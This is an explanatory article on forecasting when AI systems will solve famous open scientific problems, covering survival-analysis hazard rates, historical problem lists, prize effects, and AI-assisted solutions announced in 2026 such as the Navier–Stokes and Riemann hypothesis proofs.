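# Forecasting when AI will solve long-standing open scientific problems

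## What counts as an open problem, and as its solution by an AI?

Forecasting when artificial intelligence (AI) will solve long-standing scientific problems is a branch of technology forecasting that puts probabilities and dates on events such as a computer system's proof of a famous conjecture. For years forecasters had almost no successes to learn from. On 8 September 2026, the AI company OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the competing company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, after working on it with the company's model Claude. Nearly all the data on such solutions comes from mathematics. Even there, "solved" has several meanings, and a forecast can come true under one of them years before it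 does under another.

### Conjectures and experimental questions

An open problem is a precisely stated question that specialists have tried and failed to answer. Christian Goldbach posed one in a 1742 letter to Leonhard Euler. In modern form, the question is whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which are whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves. For example, 10 is 3 + 7, and 28 is 5 + 23. Computers have confirmed the pattern for every even number up to 4 × 10^18 (four billion billion), but nobody has proved that it always holds, so the problem is still open after 284 years.

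Goldbach's statement is a conjecture, meaning that mathematicians believe it but have not been able to prove it. To resolve it, someone must either prove it for every even number greater than 2 or find one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked about two billion billion even numbers without finding an exception, but this is not a proof, because infinitely many remain.

Experimental sciences use a different standard. Physicists will accept an answer to what dark matter consists of based on strong enough evidence rather than logical proof, and better evidence could later overturn it. In mathematics, by contrast, "once a theorem is proven it stays proven", as djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. Sometimes both standards apply to the same question. The Yang–Mills equations underlie the modern theory of the forces between elementary particles. According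 to the Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that promotes mathematics, experiments and computer simulations suggest that the quantum versions of these equations have a "mass gap", meaning roughly that the lightest particle they allow has a mass above zero. Physicists can treat the mass gap as a fact for many purposes, but no one has proved it, and for mathematicians it is one of the hardest open problems. A forecast of when an experimental question will be settled therefore has to specify whose acceptance counts and how much of it is required.

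Partial solutions also need to be counted carefully. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published results from an unreleased model on 372 open problems. By OpenAI's own count, as reported in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. A special case can be worth publishing, but it leaves the problem open, so a tally that mixes special cases with full solutions overstates how many problems have been solved.

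### Announcement, confirmation, prize

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, dates Grigori Perelman's solution to 2003. The institute declared that the conditions for the prize had been met in 2010, seven years after publication. Whether a forecast of 2005 was too late or too early therefore depends on which of these dates counts as the date of the solution.

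The announcement date is the earliest date available for a solution, and the least reliable. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and fourteen that had needed repairs. They note that repairs are normal in research mathematics, and three withdrawals out of 372 is under 1%, but anyone who records solutions on the day of announcement will have to remove some later.

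The next step is confirmation, which for a major result has traditionally meant that specialists read the argument line by line. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) notes that this usually takes months. Software can now do much of this checking.

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The best-known one is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura first developed in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that computer code is correct, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A person or an AI writes the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean's language, and Lean accepts the proof only if each line follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. Lean doesn't check whether the theorem in the file is the one that mathematicians meant. Suppose a file mistakenly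 defined "prime" so loosely that every odd number qualified. Any even number is 1 plus an odd number, so Lean would accept a proof of "Goldbach's conjecture" a few lines long. People must therefore compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem. A reader who commented on the Computational Complexity post thought a Lean proof was more likely to fail because of this kind of mistake than because of a bug in Lean itself. 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

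Mathematicians used to announce a result first and wait for confirmation. With Lean, both can also happen on nearly the same day. In the Navier–Stokes work, one researcher held back a result because its Lean check had not finished. The Computational Complexity post describes Lean as a time-stamp, a way to claim a theorem before anyone has written a readable account of it.

The prize comes last, and the institute has made it slow on purpose. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) set three conditions that a solution must meet before the institute will consider it:

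- A "qualifying outlet" must have published it. Normally this means a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, with a named editorial board and a published refereeing process.
- At least two years must have passed since that publication.
- Mathematicians around the world must have come to accept it. The institute judges this from such signs as the articles, conferences and awards that the solution has attracted.

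Nobody can submit a solution to the institute directly. If the conditions hold and the institute thinks a solution merits a closer look, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area, and decides after the committee reports. For Navier–Stokes and for P versus NP, a problem about the limits of efficient computation, an answer in either direction can win the prize. For the other problems, a counterexample wins only if it effectively settles the problem; one that only requires the problem to be reworded may earn a small separate award. The institute can also share the prize money with people whose earlier insights were essential to the solution. The rules refer to "persons" and "solvers" and contain nothing about AI.

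Alpöge released the Riemann proof as Lean code and announced it on a personal website, which is not a qualifying outlet for the Millennium Prize. Even if a journal had published it the same day, the required two-year wait would run to 20 November 2028. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute acknowledged that the proof had been "found and formally verified" but wrote that the road to "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It conceded that the rules were written when formal verification was far less developed, but kept them because it believes they protect the acceptance that comes from understanding as well as correctness. A forecast tied to the prize therefore partly predicts how fast people can understand a proof.

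### How much of the work was the AI's?

An AI can deserve more or less credit for solving a problem. It deserves the least when it finds a solution that was published long ago but that the maintainers of a problem list had missed. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) built a test from problems collected from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, they use a scale from Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. At one end, the model reproduces an answer from its training data. Towards the other, it recombines known results and techniques in ways that can amount to real research. They warn that it can be hard to judge where a given solution falls, and that outsiders seldom know how much guidance the model had, because the prompts behind many announced results are unpublished.

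Some solutions come from people and AI exchanging ideas. The research group Epoch AI, which maintains a list of unsolved problems as a test for AI systems, has had to decide case by case how to label these results. It marks a problem "solved by AI" only if the AI contributed the core ideas beyond reasonable doubt. Two cases arrived within a day of each other in August 2026. The first problem was whether some polynomial with rational coefficients has the symmetry group M23. A team using AI showed that one does, but an author said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and the machine reasoning, and Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. The second was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A researcher at Anthropic credited three people and Claude, and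 Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI.

Some problems fitted neither of Epoch AI's two original labels well, so on 16 September it added a third, "human + AI", for those in which the AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. It also relabelled several earlier entries. Epoch AI suggests that anyone who needs only two categories, human and AI, should count this group as AI. The choice matters for forecasting, because counting the group as AI gives an earlier date for "the first solution by AI". For most purposes, it is enough to call a problem AI-solved if the AI supplied the decisive ideas itself, and AI-assisted if people and AI both supplied essential ones.

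At the top of the scale, the AI works alone. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. A person still decides what goes into the prompt. *Mathematics and AI* (Goldberg, 2026), by an Oxford computer scientist, gives a template containing the problem, perhaps two earlier results to build on, an instruction to keep trying, and a request for a Lean certificate and a paper. Choosing the two earlier results may be a large part of the insight or none of it, and readers can seldom tell which, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its proofs.

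Crediting a solution to AI is also harder when it uses people's earlier ideas. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's paper presents its solution as the joint output of mathematicians and AI models, and that the strategy closely follows one that three mathematicians had suggested earlier. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work. But a forecaster who wants to know which problem will be solved next needs to know whether people have already suggested a strategy, and labeling a solution "AI" or "human" leaves that out.

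### The vocabulary of forecasting

Forecasters' main tool, borrowed from survival statistics, is the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that a problem still open is resolved. If the rate is 2%, about two of 100 open problems are resolved in the first year, and the share still open after *t* years is 0.98 to the power *t*. Half the problems are still open after about 34 years, the group's half-life. At a hazard rate of 20%, the half-life would be about three years.

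The calculation assumes a constant hazard rate, so a problem open for two centuries is as likely to be solved next year as one posed last spring. Real collections contain both easy and hard problems. The easy ones are solved first, which lowers the average hazard rate among those still open, but a better tool raises it again.

A base rate is how often similar events have happened before, and forecasters use it as a starting point. It depends heavily on the date from which they start counting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview from before the solutions of 2026, the superforecaster Dan Mayland (someone with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) declined to assume a rate of one Millennium problem solved every 25 years, because most of the problems are far older than the prize. He put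 their average age at about 100 years. Seven problems at 100 years each make 700 problem-years with one solution, or about 0.14% per problem per year. Counting only from 2000 gives roughly 0.65%, more than four times as much. Either rate would have been a poor guide to 2026, when two of the remaining six problems were solved.

When many people forecast the same event, analysts usually report the median, which is the middle forecast when all are ranked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI specialists and superforecasters how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2030. The experts' median was 20.4%. Mayland said 40%. For a question about dates, a single forecaster's median is the date by which that person thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

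Every forecasting question needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. Here "solved" meant that the Clay Mathematics Institute had recognised the solution. "Substantially help" meant that five specialists would agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because Clay waits two years before recognising a solution, so the figure was not a judgement of what AI could do.

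### Why people want such forecasts

Mathematicians have the most direct interest. A doctoral student commits years to a problem, so one that AI will soon solve is a bad thesis topic. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who holds the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, says in Japan Today's *AI challenges maths by solving the unsolvable*, "All the avenues of research I had are now gone". Goldberg, who admits not foreseeing the change, worries most about young mathematicians, because departments judge them largely by the problems they solve and AI may leave them too few to build a career on.

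Open problems also measure AI ability, and they have an advantage over exam questions because nobody has an answer key that could have leaked into the training data. An old solution may still exist in the literature, as the lowest grade of AI contribution shows. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives a further reason to fix a list of problems beforehand. Announced successes are impressive but do not show how common such successes are among problems that mathematicians care about, whereas a fixed list allows a success rate to be calculated. The list may also show when AI begins to invent new theory. Epoch AI had not yet seen this in July 2026, when the best results so far had applied known techniques.

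Some people watch the list for signs of danger. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He calls the Riemann hypothesis the mathematical result that people had most clearly named in advance as an alarm. Naming it in advance matters because, after any run of solved problems, a sceptic can say that AI happened to solve the ones that suited it. That objection is much weaker for a problem chosen decades earlier. Yudkowsky also argues that the methods behind the proof should work on anything with a definite test of success, including building better AI. That is a prediction about fields other than mathematics, and the proof alone cannot establish it.

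## How long did open problems last before AI could help?

Before AI could help, a famous open mathematical conjecture had roughly a 0.6% chance of being resolved in any given year. This estimate comes from a small study by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, which Bergal (2020) describes in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. In 2014 the group gathered conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and looked up the year each one dated from and the year it was resolved, if it had been. In 2020 it updated the list with any changes in status, then estimated the share of conjectures still open at each age. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the results closely, although Bergal's summary rounds this to "about 100 years".

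### Counting the problems that nobody has solved yet

Averaging the time mathematicians took to solve past problems underestimates how long problems last, because it leaves out those still open. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures proved since 1960, including the Adams conjecture, which took 8 years, the Weil conjectures (24), the Burnside conjecture (60) and the Heawood conjecture (78). The average of these four is about 43 years, but a list of proved conjectures can't include Goldbach's, which is still open after 284 years.

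Hisano and Sornette (2012) recount in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* that in December 2010, New Scientist magazine estimated a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024, based on how long 18 solved problems had stayed open. A reader soon pointed out that the method included only solved problems.

AI Impacts avoided the mistake by using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. In a made-up example with six problems, mathematicians solved problem A after 10 years, B after 30, D after 60, E after 90 and F after 150, while problem C is 40 years old and still open. The estimator goes through these ages in order. At each age when a problem was solved, it calculates what share of the problems still open just before then stayed open, and multiplies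 the running total by that share.

| Age (years) | Event | Open just before | Share that stayed open | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A solved | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 30 | B solved | 5 | 4/5 | 67% |
| 40 | C reaches its present age | 4 | no change | 67% |
| 60 | D solved | 3 | 2/3 | 44% |
| 90 | E solved | 2 | 1/2 | 22% |
| 150 | F solved | 1 | 0 | 0% |

If *n* problems were open just before a given age and mathematicians solved *d* of them at that age, the estimate is multiplied by 1 − *d*/*n*. Problem C counts as open at ages 10 and 30 but leaves the calculation after 40 years, because nobody knows yet what will happen to it at 41. Leaving C out would give 40% still open after 60 years instead of 44%, and treating it as solved at 40 would give 33%. The error is small with one open problem in six, but in Hisano and Sornette's data, 84 of 144 conjectures were open.

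The last row of the table shows a weakness of the method. The estimate drops to zero as soon as the longest-lived problem in the set is solved, so at that point it depends on a single case. The AI Impacts data also dropped to zero at its final point, 750 years. The group left that point out when fitting the exponential curve because the spreadsheet function couldn't handle a value of zero. The fitted curve puts about 1% of conjectures still open at 750 years, which is close enough to zero that Bergal considers the point a reasonable fit.

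### From the half-life to a yearly chance

If the hazard rate is a constant *λ*, the share of problems still open after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). Half are still open after 117 years, so *λ* = ln 2 / 117 ≈ 0.0059, or about 0.6% a year. The average lifetime is 1/*λ*, or about 169 years, which is longer than the half-life because a few very old problems raise the average.

Six Millennium Prize Problems were open at the start of 2026. At this hazard rate, the chance that all six would stay unsolved through the year was 0.9941 to the power 6, or 96.5%. The chance that at least one would be solved was therefore 3.5%, equivalent to about one solution every 28 years.

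A longer list of problems should produce solutions more often. The prediction-market question *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* covers those that Wikipedia listed as open on 1 August 2025, including the Riemann hypothesis, Goldbach's conjecture and the twin prime conjecture. At a rate of 0.59% a year for each conjecture, mathematicians should solve about three every four years, and nearly half of all years would pass without a solution.

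Both calculations for a single year assume that the problems are independent, but one new method can solve several related conjectures at once. Solutions then come in clusters, and more years pass without one, though the expected number of solutions stays the same. A decade with few solutions is therefore weaker evidence of a low hazard rate than it would be if the problems were independent.

### Why the estimate is rough

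Wikipedia lists the conjectures that people remember, and Bergal names several ways in which these may differ from conjectures in general:

- People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it. The list would then lack old conjectures that are still open, and the estimated hazard rate would be too high.
- Very recent solutions are probably easier to remember too, which again makes solutions look more frequent than they were.
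- Conjectures that were especially hard may have become famous for that reason. This makes the hazard rate too low for an ordinary conjecture, though not necessarily for a famous one.

Bergal also warns that the last part of the curve is based on few data points. These biases work in different directions, and nobody has measured how large they are.

Hisano and Sornette found signs of the third bias in a similar dataset. They started with about 160 conjectures from Wikipedia and dropped 16 whose dates they couldn't establish. Of the remaining 144, 60 had been solved by January 2012. Many conjectures with waits of a few years to a few decades seemed to be missing. Hisano and Sornette suggest that a conjecture usually has to resist attempts to solve it for a long time, or play a notable part in the history of mathematics, before anyone adds it to such a list.

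Their main objection is that mathematics has changed too much. The number of new conjectures in their data grew by about 2% a year, tripling every 55 years. World population, which they use as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians, grew at a similar rate, though they note that it probably understates the growth in the number of mathematicians. Because most conjectures are recent, a collection of solved ones will contain few long waits even if long waits are common. A graph of waiting times therefore partly reflects the growth of mathematics, which obscures the underlying distribution.

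The Kaplan–Meier estimator solves part of this problem, because it compares each conjecture only with others that reached the same age. But it can't correct for a hazard rate that changes from one century to the next. Its estimate for the first 30 years after a conjecture is posed combines conjectures from the 18th century with ones from the 1970s, when far more people were working on mathematics. The number of conjectures also grew. If it kept pace with the number of mathematicians, the effort per conjecture may have stayed about the same, which could explain why a constant hazard rate fits as well as it does.

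There is also too little data to tell what shape the distribution has. Hisano and Sornette simulated collections of conjectures using four types of distribution, and none fitted significantly better than the others. They chose the exponential because it was the simplest. Their best estimate was a hazard rate of 1% a year, which gives a half-life of 69 years rather than 117. At that rate, the chance of at least one solution among six Millennium problems would be about 6% a year, and about 1.3 of the 129 listed conjectures would be solved each year. But they say only that they "cannot really reject" the 1% rate, and about half a dozen solved conjectures clearly departed from the model.

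They nevertheless used it to revisit New Scientist's forecast for P versus NP, and got 41% by 2024. This matches what a constant 1% a year gives for the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely. But by 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution. Under a constant hazard rate, past years don't affect the chance of a solution in later ones, so the chance for the remaining 12 years was only about 11%. The AI Impacts rate would make it 7%. The problem was still unsolved after 2024, as both lower figures would suggest, but a single outcome is weak evidence against 41% or 50%.

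*Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton and Regan, 2019) compares the constant rate, under which a problem's age doesn't matter, with the rule that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. Suppose someone comes across a problem at a random moment in its life, *t* years after it was posed. There is a 75% chance that the problem hasn't yet entered the last quarter of its life, in which case it will last at least another *t*/3 years. For Goldbach's conjecture, this gives a 75% chance of staying open for at least another 95 years, compared with 57% under a constant hazard rate of 0.59% a year.

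Under this rule the hazard rate at age *t* is 1/*t*, so it falls as the problem gets older. It is 0.35% a year for Goldbach's conjecture and equals the AI Impacts rate for a problem 169 years old. The rule's weakness is that it assumes we observe the problem at a random moment in its lifetime. Lipton heard about P versus NP within months of its appearance in 1971, and anyone who applied the rule then would have predicted that it would be solved almost immediately. Lipton and Regan point out that the constant rate is at least based on data. Still, the rate probably declines somewhat with age, because easier problems tend to be solved first.

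Ivan Gusev, a reader commenting on the same post, raised a different objection. Gusev thought the chance of a solution jumps when a new tool arrives and then fades, so counting years alone misses the main cause. Neither a constant rate nor one that declines smoothly as a problem ages allows for such jumps, so anyone using the historical figure today has to adjust it for AI.

A hazard rate of about 0.5% to 1% a year is a sensible summary for already famous conjectures before AI, though it is reliable only to an order of magnitude. It is more useful for predicting how many problems on a long list will be solved over a decade or two than for predicting when any one of them will be. We can infer little from it about obscure conjectures, which are mostly missing from the data.

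Better data would come from a register that recorded problems when people posed them, before anyone knew which would become famous. Group theorists, who study the mathematics of symmetry, have kept one since 1965. *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook* (Khukhro and Mazurov, 2014) is now in its 21st issue, dated 2026, and includes an archive of solved problems. A survival curve based on it would depend much less on which problems people remember, though it would cover only one field.

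### Hilbert's list and the Millennium problems

Lists of problems fixed in advance offer a partial test, because nobody can add a problem after it has been solved. The best known is the list of 23 problems that the mathematician David Hilbert published after presenting some of them at a congress in Paris in 1900. Two are too vague to count as solved or unsolved. By the end of 2025, mathematicians agreed that nine of the other 21 had been fully solved and that six were still at least partly open. They disagreed about the remaining six.

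The disagreements are mostly about what Hilbert was asking. The first problem concerns the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that it can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. Some mathematicians regard this as the answer, while others think the question is still open.

With a half-life of 117 years, about 48% of the 21 problems, or ten, should still have been open after 125 years. The actual number is 12 if the disputed problems count as open and six if they count as solved. The prediction lies between the two, which mildly supports the estimate, but the result depends heavily on the definition of "solved".

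The timing fits less well. If each of the nine solutions is dated to the year its last part was settled, seven came by 1970 and only two in the 55 years after that. That is about 0.55% per problem per year in the first period and 0.3% in the second, even though the second had many more mathematicians. Solving the easier problems first would produce such a decline, but with only two solutions in the second period, it could also be chance.

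Some lists were resolved much faster. In 1984 the mathematician Douglas Ravenel published seven conjectures in stable homotopy theory, a branch of topology. Mathematicians proved the first in 1988 and all but one of the rest in later papers. At the AI Impacts rate, only one or two of the seven should have been resolved by 2025. Ravenel's conjectures belonged to an active research programme, while Hilbert's list was meant to occupy mathematicians for a century, so a forecaster who applies the same rate to both will be badly wrong about at least one of them.

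The Millennium Prize Problems are a smaller test. At the AI Impacts rate of 0.59% a year, the expected number solved in the 25 years from 2000 was 0.96 of the seven, and mathematicians solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Seven problems are too few for this agreement to show much. The chance of exactly one solution was about 40% at that rate, and it would still have been about 30% if the true rate were half or double that.

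The year 2026 is much harder to reconcile with the old hazard rate. At that rate, the chance of two or more of the six remaining problems being solved in a single year was about 1 in 2,000. Even at double the rate, it would be only about 1 in 500. Luck is possible, but a change in the hazard rate is far more plausible.

These tests also share some problems. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is on Hilbert's list, the Millennium list, the list that the mathematician Steve Smale drew up in 1998, and Wikipedia's list of conjectures. Agreement between the datasets is therefore weaker evidence than if each contained different problems.

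### The problems of Paul Erdős

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left a much larger collection, most of it far less famous. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), report that an online database listed 1,105 of these problems on 31 October 2025, of which 685 (62%) were still open. AI began to change the totals substantially soon afterwards.

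At the AI Impacts rate, a group of problems would take about 80 years to reach that level. Erdős was born in 1913 and posed problems for most of his long life, so the typical problem was probably less than 80 years old in 2025. That suggests his problems had a higher hazard rate than the conjectures on Wikipedia. A likely reason, given in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), is that many Erdős problems never attracted much attention and turned out to be easy once somebody made a modest effort.

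The true hazard rate may be even higher, because some of the 685 problems already had solutions that nobody had noticed. Sawhney and Sellke explain that "open" in the database means roughly that at least one professional mathematician had looked for a published solution and not found one.

Erdős attached cash prizes to some of the problems, and the payments give another measure. In 1998 the mathematicians Fan Chung and Ronald Graham published a book of about 200 Erdős problems in graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math* (2017), they had paid out on only three in the 19 years since. Most of the problems never carried a prize. The *All Problems* list on *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, a website that continues the book, shows a prize for only 20 of about 170 entries. If the proportion in the book was similar, Chung and Graham paid out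 on between 0.7% and 0.8% of the problems with prizes each year. This is close to the estimates for famous conjectures, although with only three payments the true rate could easily have been two or three times higher or lower.

### Did prize money shorten the wait?

Erdős set his prize amounts partly by how hard the problems seemed. Graham told Quanta Magazine that Erdős would think about a problem, fail to see how to solve it, and decide it might be worth $25 or $100. Adamczewski and Bloom write that the sums reflected Erdős's view of a problem's importance, difficulty or both.

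The prize could also rise while a problem stayed open. In 1946, Erdős first posed the unit distance problem, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Thomas Bloom, who runs the online database, writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that the higher prize of $500 seems to have first appeared in print in 1995. By then the problem was 49 years old, and it stayed open until an AI resolved it in 2026. If prizes go to the problems that have resisted longest, problems with large prizes will have long waits even if the money speeds up the work. So comparing the waits of problems with and without prizes can't show whether the money helped.

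Some anecdotal evidence suggests that prize money motivated mathematicians. In 1974 Erdős paid the Hungarian mathematician Endre Szemerédi $1,000 for solving a problem. Graham recalled that Szemerédi took it on after saying the money would be useful. But Perelman turned down the million-dollar prize for the Poincaré conjecture.

Prizes for technical feats have been won much sooner. AI Impacts (2022) compiled a dataset of prizes that sponsors announced before anyone had achieved the goal. The table shows the five individual non-mathematical prizes in its summary that had a single winner.

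| Prize | Goal | Announced | Won | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude Prize | Finding longitude at sea | 1714 | 1735 | 21 |
| Orteig Prize | Nonstop flight between New York and Paris | 1919 | 1927 | 8 |
| Kremer Prize | Human-powered flight | 1959 | 1977 | 18 |
| DARPA Grand Challenge | Driverless car race in the desert | 2004 | 2005 | 1 |
| NASA Green Flight Challenge | Fuel-efficient aircraft | 2009 | 2011 | 2 |

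The median wait for the prizes that were won is eight years. Five wins in a total of 50 years of waiting would be a hazard rate of 10% a year, about 17 times the rate for famous conjectures, but this repeats New Scientist's mistake of counting only the successes. The same dataset includes six awards by the XPrize foundation, only one of which had been won by 2022. AI Impacts spent 10 to 12 hours on the research and describes the project as incomplete, so it may also have missed forgotten prizes that nobody won.

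The dates are uncertain as well. AI Impacts dates the winning of the original Longitude Prize to 1735. But according to *How long will it take to solve the #longitudeprize challenge?* (2014), from the modern Longitude Prize, John Harrison, who built the winning clock, received the final reward only after King George III intervened, long after Harrison had met the original conditions. George III became king in 1760, so the final payment came at least 25 years after AI Impacts' date.

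Most of the difference from mathematics probably comes from how people choose the goals. A sponsor who wants a winner will pick something that looks almost possible. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions*, the businessman Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 in 1919 for a longer flight in a kind of machine that already existed. The Clay Mathematics Institute, by contrast, chose problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve. Feats like the one Orteig chose are also engineering targets rather than questions about nature, so we can't assume a similarly short wait for a problem such as the composition of dark matter.

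Research on prizes doesn't settle the matter. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reviewed the evidence for the funder Open Philanthropy. It found relatively little published work on large prizes of this kind and had to draw on studies of other types. The Living Library's *The impact of innovation inducement prizes*, a summary of an earlier review, states that the impact of these prizes is "still not understood".

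In mathematics, the clearest finding is that prizes were offered for the hard problems. The Millennium problems had about the same hazard rate after 2000 as famous conjectures in general, so there is no sign that the million-dollar prize made a large difference. A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed, because even doubling the rate would have raised the expected number of solutions by 2025 only from about one to about two.

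## Which famous problems has AI solved, and how?

Between May and early December 2026, AI systems played a large part in settling six famous problems, the oldest posed in 1859 and the newest in 1979. The old hazard rate cannot explain these solutions. Some of the problems needed only a counterexample, while others needed an argument that covers infinitely many cases. How much of the work people did also varied widely.

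### Two conjectures disproved

The first was Erdős's unit distance conjecture. A regular hexagon with sides of length one has seven points at its corners and centre, and 12 pairs of these points are exactly one unit apart, six joining neighbouring corners and six joining the centre to a corner.

For a large number of points, *n*, a fine square grid gives many pairs exactly one unit apart. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, each point away from the edge has 12 others at a distance of exactly one. Four of them are five steps along a row or column, and eight are three steps in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². A spacing of 1/√325 gives 24. Finer grids can raise the number without limit, but extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and specifically that the number of unit distances per point grows more slowly than any fixed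 power of *n*, however small.

An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. The conjecture is about growth, so no single arrangement of points could refute it. The model had to describe an endless family of arrangements and prove that their unit distances per point grow at least as fast as some fixed positive power of *n*. Nine outside mathematicians verified the argument, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). The disproof does not determine the largest possible growth rate, which was Erdős's original question.

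The model was a general-purpose reasoning system rather than one built for geometry. OpenAI said it worked without step-by-step human guidance, according to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes*. But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the Fields medallist Tim Gowers as saying that the model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". Gowers nevertheless thought it right that no human had received credit for the solution itself, and by that standard AI solved the problem.

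Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the second conjecture, now called the Jacobian conjecture, in 1939. It concerns maps made of polynomials, such as the one that turns a pair of numbers (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*). Another polynomial map undoes this one by turning the output (*u*, *v*) into (*u* − *v*², *v*), which is the original pair (*x*, *y*).

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks small regions around each point. If the determinant is nowhere zero, anyone who knows roughly where a point started can work out its exact position from the output. But the map may still send two distant points to the same place, and then no formula can undo it. Keller conjectured that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it. Several mathematicians published proofs that turned out to be wrong, and Smale included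 the conjecture in his 1998 list.

By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three dimensions. Adding extra variables and leaving them unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension too. The counterexample does not settle the two-dimensional case.

Checking a counterexample like this is routine algebra: one multiplies out the determinant to confirm that it is constant, then confirms that two different points give the same output. Finding one is much harder. A polynomial of degree 7 in three variables can have 120 terms, so a map made of three such polynomials has up to 360 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 maps to try. Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), called the example extremely quick to verify and highly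 unlikely to be found by brute force. Its correctness was never in much doubt, so people's main contribution to confirming it was to explain why it works.

On August 23rd, Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which roughly means that one can consistently use complex numbers as coordinates on it. The accompanying paper, written with Claude, ran to nearly 100 pages, and a specialist quoted by Quanta Magazine complained that it was badly written. The same month, Claude raised the share of the zeta function's zeros known to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic describes this result as a by-product of asking Claude to prove the hypothesis.

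### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous rather than as a collection of molecules. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they have solutions in a generalised sense, but not that the solutions always stay smooth. The open question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity (also called a blow-up), where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, works against a blow-up by evening out differences in speed. A real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so a singularity would mean that the equations no longer described a real fluid.

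The Clay Mathematics Institute's official version of the Navier–Stokes problem contains four statements, labelled A to D, and a proof of any one of them is enough. A and B say that a fluid with no outside force acting on it stays smooth for ever. A covers a fluid filling all of space, and B covers one whose motion repeats periodically in every direction. C and D say that, in the same two settings, some smooth outside force makes the motion break down. A and C could both be true, since fluids left alone might always stay smooth even if a carefully chosen force could make one break down.

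OpenAI's system proved C and D. In its solution, described in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid begins at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inwards, becoming longer and thinner. It speeds up as it shrinks, while its energy stays finite. Several terms in the equations become enormous near the singularity, and the hard part was making them cancel so precisely that the outside force remains smooth.

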